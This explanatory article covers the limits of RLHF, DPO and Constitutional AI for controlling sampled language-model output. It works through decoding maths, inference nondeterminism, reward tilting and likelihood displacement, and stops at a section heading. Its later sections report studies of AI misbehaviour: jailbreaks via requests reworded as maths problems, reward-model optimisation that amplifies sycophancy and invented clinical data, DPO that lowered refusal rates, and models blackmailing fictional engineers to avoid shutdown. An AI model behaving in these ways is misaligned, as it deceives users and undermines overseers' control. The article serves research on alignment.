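# Limits of RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI for controlling the sampled output of language models

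## Where does chance enter a language model's output, and why might training not remove it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first fit the weights to a very large body of text so that the model can predict how a passage continues, then train it further to give useful answers that keep to certain rules. Well-known methods for this further training include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and Constitutional AI. RLHF rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer, DPO trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and Constitutional AI relies largely on judgements from a model that applies a written list of principles. All three are forms of weight-space alignment, which means they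 change the weights to make wanted answers more likely and unwanted ones less likely.

The phrase "more likely" is literal. A trained model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and software then uses those probabilities to pick one, usually at random. Some researchers conclude that training of this kind can make failures rarer but cannot guarantee behaviour. The strength of that argument depends on the details of this process, starting with how the software chooses a single word.

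### From scores to a drawn token

The unit of text is the token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far (the user's question, any background instructions, and whatever the model has already written), the weights yield one score for each token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

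$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a setting separate from the weights. The decoder, the software that selects tokens, draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The weights then score the whole vocabulary again for the longer text, and this repeats until the answer ends.

To see what temperature does, suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse, and the first token of the model's answer can only be "Sorry" (score 4), "Sure" (score 1) or "That" (score 0).

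| First token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 4 | 93.6% | 99.72% |
| "Sure" | 1 | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| "That" | 0 | 1.7% | 0.03% |

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, and each token's probability is its exponential divided by that sum. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps and makes "Sure" about nineteen times less likely. The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so softmax by itself never gives any token, however absurd, a probability of exactly zero.

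For a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ to an input $x$, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Weight-space alignment reshapes the output distribution, which is the set of probabilities of all possible answers to one input. There are too many possible answers to check one by one. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token continuations.

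To draw a token, a pseudo-random number generator produces a number between 0 and 1. The decoder divides that interval into segments, one for each token and as long as its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. The generator starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed gives the same answer if the weights, text, settings and arithmetic are also the same. Hydari and Iqbal therefore warn against reading "stochastic" as "unrepeatable". But fixing the seed doesn't make a run any safer, because the sample it reproduces may be a bad one.

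Decoders can also trim the distribution before drawing from it. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top-ranked group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the rest to zero and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one. With $p = 0.95$ and a temperature of 1, the example keeps "Sorry" and "Sure" and drops "That", which makes "Sure" slightly more likely than before. With $p = 0.9$, only "Sorry" remains, so it is always drawn. Truncation therefore gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, but it selects them by rank, regardless of what they would lead to. A token that leads to a harmful continuation stays in if it ranks high enough.

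Greedy decoding, the limiting case as temperature approaches zero, takes the most probable token at every step without sampling. In practice, a temperature setting of zero usually means greedy decoding, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Greedy decoding removes the chance in sampling by always picking the most likely next token, but that token can begin the wrong answer. Suppose the model should refuse another request, but gives "Sure" a 51% probability as the first token and "Sorry" 49%. Sampling would open with a refusal about half the time, while greedy decoding would open with "Sure" every time. Whether greedy decoding helps therefore depends on which opening the model favors for that request. It also chooses one token at a time, so the full answer it produces may not be the most likely one.

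Inputs vary too. Rewording a question changes the model's scores at every step, so greedy decoding fixes the answer only for one exact text. The problem grows when the model works as an agent, with software that turns its output into actions such as searches, database queries or payments and feeds the results back in. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, web pages and databases change between runs. When they do, a second run doesn't repeat the first.

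Greedy decoding is also not fully repeatable for identical inputs, at least on ordinary shared servers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified the main cause as variation in the number of requests a server processes together. The size of this batch can alter the order in which the chips add numbers, and the order affects the result because computers keep a limited number of digits. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The load on the server, which no individual user can see or control, can therefore change the last digits of the tokens' scores. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, this can swap them, and everything after the swap may differ.

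The lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacement routines are slower. In a test on a smaller model, the improved deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fault in SGLang, a program for serving models, and presents a deterministic mode to fix it. Numerical variation is therefore an engineering problem with a known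 remedy, and an argument against training based on it alone would be weak.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a half-billion-parameter model running alone with the same model running in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and in every case the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. These changes are not strictly random, because the same batch shape gives the same result each time. They then trained small models to widen the gap between the two leading tokens. On a set of school mathematics problems, this training reduced the share of answers that differed at any point between running alone and running in a batch from 53.8% to 38.1%.

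The variation can affect accuracy as well as phrasing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these combinations with a common 16-bit number format, but hardly varied with a 32-bit one.

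The person calling the model may also be unable to set the temperature. According to the routing service OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 no longer support temperature or top-p and ignore any value a caller sends. For Claude models that do accept a temperature, AWS's *Request and Response* documentation gives a default of 1 and a permitted range from 0 to 1.

### Which variation matters

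Variation between answers matters for control when it changes whether the model refuses or complies, or which action it takes. Most variation is harmless. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both acceptable answers, and a chatbot can word its refusals differently each day without causing a problem.

Hydari and Iqbal make this distinction between surface wording and action, and their running example shows how little may separate the two. A customer-support agent must choose among four actions. At a temperature of 1, its scores give a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of escalating the case, 14.2% of asking for clarification and 1.9% of denying the request. One random draw then decides what happens to the customer. In another of their examples, a database query selects records whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in the next. The two queries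 have almost the same text but return different records, which the agent then uses in its later steps.

The useful measure, then, is the residual failure rate: the share of outputs that still break the intended rule after training, for stated inputs and settings. If $q(x)$ is the share of traffic that input $x$ makes up, the rate is

$$R = \sum_x q(x)\, P(\text{failure} \mid x)$$

As the formula shows, readers can't tell from a failure rate alone whether random sampling causes the failures. A rate of 1% could mean that every input fails one time in a hundred, or that one input in a hundred fails every time and the rest never do. Sampling causes the failures only in the first case. In the second, repeating a request doesn't change whether it fails, and greedy decoding would leave the rate the same.

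The rate also changes with $q(x)$, even when the weights are fixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 313 harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and the model answered 8.1% of them harmfully. After further training on a written character description, the rate was at most 1.4%. When the requests were in plain language, none of the models, including the original, gave a harmful answer. The original model's measured rate is therefore either zero or 8.1%, depending on how people word the requests.

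An attacker looks for an $x$ in the formula that has a high chance of failure and sends that one, so the average failure rate over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker, who need not be the user, tries to redirect the model by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page or an email.

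### The argument in premises

With these pieces in place, the case against relying on weight-space alignment alone runs as follows.

1. Training of this kind changes the probabilities of a model's outputs.
2. It leaves some probability on outputs that count as failures.
3. Deployment draws very many samples, from varied and sometimes hostile inputs.
4. Therefore some failures will occur.
5. Therefore any failure that nobody can tolerate needs a limit that does not depend on the draw.

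A limit in the sense of step 5 would be, for instance, a payment system that rejects every transfer above a fixed sum, whatever tokens the model has produced. Drawing more samples and taking a vote is not such a limit. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give a standard approximation for how much $K$ samples are worth when any two have correlation $\bar\rho$:

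$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\bar\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred samples carry about as much information as two independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes, but it is fairly clear that voting averages out random variation between samples and leaves in place any error they share.

Cai and colleagues also state the premises about training in statistical terms. They write that alignment installs "a learned constraint prior", meaning a tendency in place before the model produces an output. This makes bad outputs less likely by default, but it does not include a step that checks the actual output and rejects it if it is bad. They infer that alignment reduces the need for outside checks but cannot eliminate it, which is close to step 5.

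In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) say that RLHF and Constitutional AI yield "probabilistic rather than deterministic compliance", which they expect to degrade in open-ended or adversarial settings. Yet they object to rules that act only from outside the agent, and propose that the agent consult a set of written rules in its own reasoning before each consequential action. That reasoning is also sampled text. They acknowledge that the same query about the rules can produce different answers on different runs, so the method cannot guarantee compliance, and they ask for logging and monitoring to catch the lapses.

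In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe the guarantees that such training offers as "fundamentally statistical rather than formal". They argue for controlling the system while it runs, as safety layers do for robots, though they claim no absolute guarantee for their own version. They stress that training examples only sparsely cover an effectively unlimited space of conversations, and that human raters bring their own assumptions and biases. Neither problem comes from random sampling, so a model that decoded greedily on perfectly repeatable hardware would have the same gaps in its training.

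## How do RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI change the probability of an answer?

In theory, the best result RLHF can reach follows an exact formula, which multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. DPO aims at the same result without a separate scoring model, and Constitutional AI ends with a round of RLHF in which a model supplies many of the judgements. The formula explains why a bad answer can become very rare without disappearing, and how the same training can make a bad answer common when the scores are wrong.

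### How RLHF turns preferences into a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. That model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. The chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a preference pair. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. In the last phase, reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers like the chosen ones more often.

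Raters only ever compare two answers, so developers need a way to turn comparisons into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

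With no gap between the rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. A gap of 1 means that they choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Developers then train a reward model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Only the gaps between rewards affect the predicted preferences, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of them.

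The reinforcement learning phase looks for a model $\pi$ that does as well as possible on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model samples. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this phase. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the model could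 end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

### The optimum reweights the old model

The objective has a solution that fits on one line, and the derivation is short. For a single prompt, and leaving $x$ out of the notation, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

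$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, $\pi^*$, by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta - \log Z$. Substituting this into the bracket leaves $\log(\pi(y)/\pi^*(y)) - \log Z$, so the quantity to minimise is

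$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, only the KL term can change, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Statisticians call a distribution of this form an exponential tilt of the reference.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, one good and one bad. $Z$ cancels out of the odds, so the tilt divides the odds of the bad answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the good answer's reward minus the bad answer's. If the reference model gives the bad answer 20% of the time, its odds under that model are 1 to 4.

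| Good answer's lead in reward | Effect on the odds of the bad answer | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20% |
| 5β | divided by 148 | 0.17% |
| 10β | divided by 22,026 | about 1 in 88,000 |
| 20β | divided by 485 million | about 1 in 1.9 billion |
| −5β (the bad answer scores higher) | multiplied by 148 | 97.4% |

As with softmax, no finite lead brings the probability to zero. But the probability falls steeply as the lead grows, so a moderate majority among raters becomes near-certainty in the trained model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and raters choose the good answer 62% of the time, the lead under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.5, or 5β. If they choose it 73% of the time, the lead is 1, or 10β.

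Because these methods multiply the reference model's probabilities, the result also depends on what those probabilities were. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, point out that training towards a tilt of a frozen reference can only preserve or reweight behaviours the reference already contains. An excellent answer that the reference gives one time in a million needs a reward nearly 14β higher than that of every other answer to reach even odds.

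### When the reward is wrong

The last row of the table shows the effect of a bad reward model. The tilt amplifies whatever scores well. If the bad answer mistakenly scores 5β higher, a model trained to the optimum gives it 97.4% of the time, so better optimisation makes the model worse in this case.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a setting where only the reward could be at fault. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered 58 trivia questions after a user had stated a belief in a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two replies to each question, the correct answer and the user's, and the model's error rate was 3.1%. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. Because there were only two possible replies, the researchers could calculate the tilt exactly, without a training run.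 The tilt raised the error rate to 37.7%.

Their second experiment did involve training. A smaller model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and an auditor model scored the notes for completeness. The auditor gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with plausible readings that nobody had mentioned in the appointment. At first, only 1.6% of notes had three or more invented vital signs. The team revised the auditor's scoring rules using eight labelled notes from the model's ordinary output, then trained the model with DPO against the revised auditor. After 128 updates, the completeness score had increased, but so had the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs, to 19.8%.

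Eight ordinary notes were unlikely to include the problem, since so few notes had it. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead drew the eight notes from a distribution weighted towards rare outputs that optimisation might amplify, a technique they call envelope sampling. The share then fell to 1.0%. In the trivia test, 256 labels on ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels chosen by envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. The clinical result relies on a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of a physician's review, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, both experiments make it fairly clear that a reward model can agree with experts on nearly everything a model currently writes and be unsafe to optimise against, because its average error doesn't reveal mistakes on rare answers that training will make common.

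### When the penalty is small or the training incomplete

The penalty weight $\beta$ divides every reward gap, so lowering it strengthens the tilt in whichever direction the reward points. Halving $\beta$ takes the bad answer in the example from 0.17% to about 1 in 88,000 if the reward model is right, and from 97.4% to 99.98% if it is wrong. Changing $\beta$ never reverses the tilt, so no value of it corrects a reward that ranks the wrong answer first. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes the optimum at both extremes. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum maximises reward among the answers that the reference model can give, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the reference model itself. A strong penalty therefore keeps more of the reference model's faults, and a weak one introduces more of the reward model's.

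Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly. The derivation assumes that the probability of each answer to each prompt can be adjusted separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change made for one prompt affects others. Training also uses a finite number of sampled answers, usually through proximal policy optimization (PPO), and stops after a fixed number of steps. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis idealises training as an exact tilt.

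The objective is also a poor guide to how far the rate of rare failures has fallen. By the derivation above, a model that misses the optimum falls short of the best objective value by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. In the two-answer example with a lead of 5β, going from the reference model to the optimum improves the objective by about 0.78β. A model that still gives the bad answer 1% of the time has achieved 98.8% of that improvement. Developers who watched only the training objective would therefore see an almost flat curve, even though the failure rate could still fall to about a sixth of its current level.

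### How DPO does without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving the same formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of the tilt and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward can thus be read off from the model that is optimal for it. The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability of an answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ then gives a loss that depends on nothing except the pairs and the two models:

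$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. Each step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with the largest push on pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. DPO doesn't require fitting a reward model or sampling from the language model during training. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and matched or improved on RLHF in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

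However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, and this leaves the probabilities themselves loose. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 10% and the rejected answer 10% as well, with the remaining 80% spread over answers that nobody rated. Two very different outcomes then have the same loss:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unrated answers | Loss at β = 0.1 |
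|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.693 |
| Intended outcome | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.585 |
| Displaced outcome | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 0.585 |

In the displaced outcome, the chosen answer's probability has halved. Its log-ratio is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, while the rejected answer's is $\log 0.05 \approx -3.00$. The difference of 2.3 counts as progress, just as it does in the intended outcome. But 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to the unrated answers, which may be as good as the chosen one or much worse than the rejected one.

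The displaced model is a valid optimum in theory. It is the exact tilt for a reward that ranks the unrated answers above the chosen one, and the pair contains no evidence against such a reward. RLHF has some protection because the reward model scores whatever the model samples during training, so an answer that gains probability gets a score even if no rater has seen it. That score may be wrong, as the invented vital signs show.

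### Likelihood displacement in practice

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training, even as the training loss falls. They call the displacement benign when the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse answers.

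To find out how little it takes to cause displacement, they trained models with DPO on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", shifted probability to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to the number of training examples, limited model capacity or long answers, but none of these can explain why it occurs with one prompt and one-token answers.

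Razin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two answers. A language model represents the preceding text as a vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with a vector for each token in the vocabulary to get that token's score. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, including much of their negative meaning. The remaining direction may point more towards "Yes" than towards "No".

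For longer answers they derived a similar measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors along the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, a standard measure of how far two vectors point the same way. A higher score means more similar answers. When the team trained on subsets of a public preference dataset sorted by this score, the subsets with higher scores lost more probability on the chosen answers, in perfect order. Counting the edits that separate the two answers, an earlier proposal, did not predict displacement.

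Their safety experiment is the one relevant to control. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts, solely to make it refuse more.

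The models refused less after training. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the prompts held back for testing. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Most of the training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, almost identical one, and probability shifted from refusals in general towards compliance. These are small models from 2024, so the rates have no bearing on current systems. But the results show that a model can comply more even as its loss falls on data that rewards only refusal.

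As a remedy, Razin and colleagues propose choosing the data more carefully. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on a separate set of human-labeled answers from a range of models caused no displacement. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, so displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary use.

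Later papers have studied displacement further but have not settled the question. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step on one pair raised the chosen answer's probability and barely affected an independently written third answer. Close paraphrases of the chosen answer, however, produced what the paper calls semantic spillover, which may cause displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a bilevel method, which nests one optimisation inside another, to keep the probabilities from shifting badly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero and looks for replacements for the KL penalty that avoid this.

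In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement "a critical issue" for this family of methods. Razin and colleagues would discard similar pairs, whereas the newer paper treats them as a source of useful local information, even where a loss based on the gap between answers cannot use them safely. It counts a small change to the model as good if the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, a test that the displaced outcome in the table above would fail.

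### Constitutional AI changes the source of the judgements

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They replaced tens of thousands of human judgements with a constitution of 16 short principles and used a language model to apply them. They still relied on human labels for helpfulness.

In the first stage, a model critiques and revises its own answers. The researchers started with a model that had been trained on human feedback only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful answers. For example, one prompt asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The software then picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer using that principle. The model replies that breaking into the network invades the neighbour's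 privacy and may be illegal. The software then asks for a revision, and the model writes an answer that advises against breaking in. The researchers ran this procedure four times for each of 182,831 prompts, with a new random principle each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and samples of helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The supervised stage of Constitutional AI fine-tunes the model on fixed text, which raises the probability of that text directly, with no reward and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. In a simplified setting with one old behaviour and one new one, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved that the best fit to examples of the new behaviour alone gives the old behaviour no weight, while a reinforcement learning objective keeps whatever share of the old behaviour its target includes. But the examples in Constitutional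 AI were sampled from a model at a temperature of 1. Bai and colleagues report that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. A model that imitated this data perfectly would reproduce its remaining faults.

The supervised stage also helps the reinforcement learning that follows, which can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. Supervised training made considered refusals common from the start, so reinforcement learning needed less exploration to find them.

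In the next stage, the feedback comes from a model. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a second model, the feedback model, is given both answers and a principle, such as a request to pick the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label for the pair. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a preference model, their term for a reward model, on the mixture. They write that the procedure from there on is "exactly the same as RLHF", so the tilt, the penalty and the vulnerability to a mistaken reward all carry over.

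Constitutional AI changes the kind of mistake to expect. In the team's earlier work, human raters had favoured evasive replies to sensitive questions, and the resulting model often gave stock answers such as "I can't answer that". The model trained on the constitution was hardly ever evasive. Crowdworkers judged it more harmless than the models trained on human feedback, though the researchers had told them to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one. With too much training, however, the model became overly harsh towards users, or added the same reassurance to most replies, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

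In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels usually put almost all the probability on one option, and training on them made the assistant's answers more extreme. Restricting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests a reason, since a 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.6 and a 60% label to a gap of about 0.4. Training changes the relative probability of two answers by a factor exponential in that gap, so capping the labels greatly reduces how far one confident mistake can move the model.

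### From rules that judge answers to rules that models reason over

The 2022 constitution was a list of instructions for comparing answers. Anthropic's current one, *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), is a long document about the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. Several Claude models and many people contributed to it. According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the company is betting that a model which can reason about values will be safer in unforeseen situations than one that only follows guardrails.

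The document also plays a larger part in training than the original list did. According to Anthropic's announcement, the company uses the constitution at several stages, and Claude uses it to write training data: texts that explain the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that accord with it, and rankings of possible answers. The last two correspond roughly to the revision and feedback stages of 2022. The explanatory texts differ because they teach the model about the rules without rating any answer.

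Training on reasoning changes the route to an answer as well as the answer itself. If the model writes out some reasoning $z$ before it replies, the probability of a reply $y$ is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a model identifies the relevant rule in its reasoning 95% of the time and then breaks it in 0.5% of those cases. The other 5% of the time it misses the rule, and then breaks it in 60% of cases. The overall failure rate is about 3.5%, and 3 percentage points of that come from cases where the model missed the rule. Training that makes sound reasoning more common therefore reduces the larger source of failures. The reasoning is still sampled at random, as it is in the agents of Bandara and colleagues that consult written rules before they act.

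Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this approach at Anthropic after experiments in which models from several developers blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, Clauday's summary of the study, one model resorted to blackmail in 22% of test cases. Training it on good responses reduced this to 15%, and adding the ethical deliberation behind those responses reduced it to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios.

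A low score on a test can reflect training on that test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this type, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. If $q(x)$ in the failure-rate formula shifts to such situations, the near-zero figure no longer applies.

Anthropic has also tried model spec midtraining, in which a model learns about the written specification of how it should behave before it trains on demonstrations of that behaviour. In tests of agents under pressure to misbehave, the combination cut misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, two open-weight models. Neither step alone came close to these results. A version of deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that trains a model on written reasoning about a developer's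 rules, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The tests are Anthropic's own and use invented scenarios, but the gains are large and appear in both models, although neither model stopped misbehaving entirely.

The methods differ in what they learn from, and so in how they tend to go wrong:

| Method | Signal | What the training shifts | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human choices between two answers, extended to new answers by a reward model | The probability of every answer, by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling, at the optimum | Answers that the reward model overrates become common |
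| DPO | Choices between two answers, used directly | The ratio of chosen to rejected, relative to the reference model | Both answers lose probability to others that nobody rated |
| Constitutional AI | A model's revisions and choices under written principles, plus human choices on helpfulness | Imitation of the revised answers, then the same tilt as RLHF | The feedback model's mistakes, and harsh or formulaic replies after too much training |
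| Training on reasoning over written rules | Texts about the rules, and worked reasoning that applies them | The probability of the reasoning that leads to an answer | Reasoning that overlooks or misapplies a rule |

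## How far into a response and into the network does the training reach?

The exponential tilt treats an answer as one item with one probability. But a model writes its answer token by token, so training can make a harmful answer rare either by making the model unlikely to start one or by making it unlikely to continue one at whatever point it has reached. In 2024, researchers found that safety training had mostly made models unlikely to start harmful answers, which left replies poorly protected after the opening. Later papers have looked for the cause, tested remedies and compared what different training methods change inside the network.

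### Most of the change is in the opening

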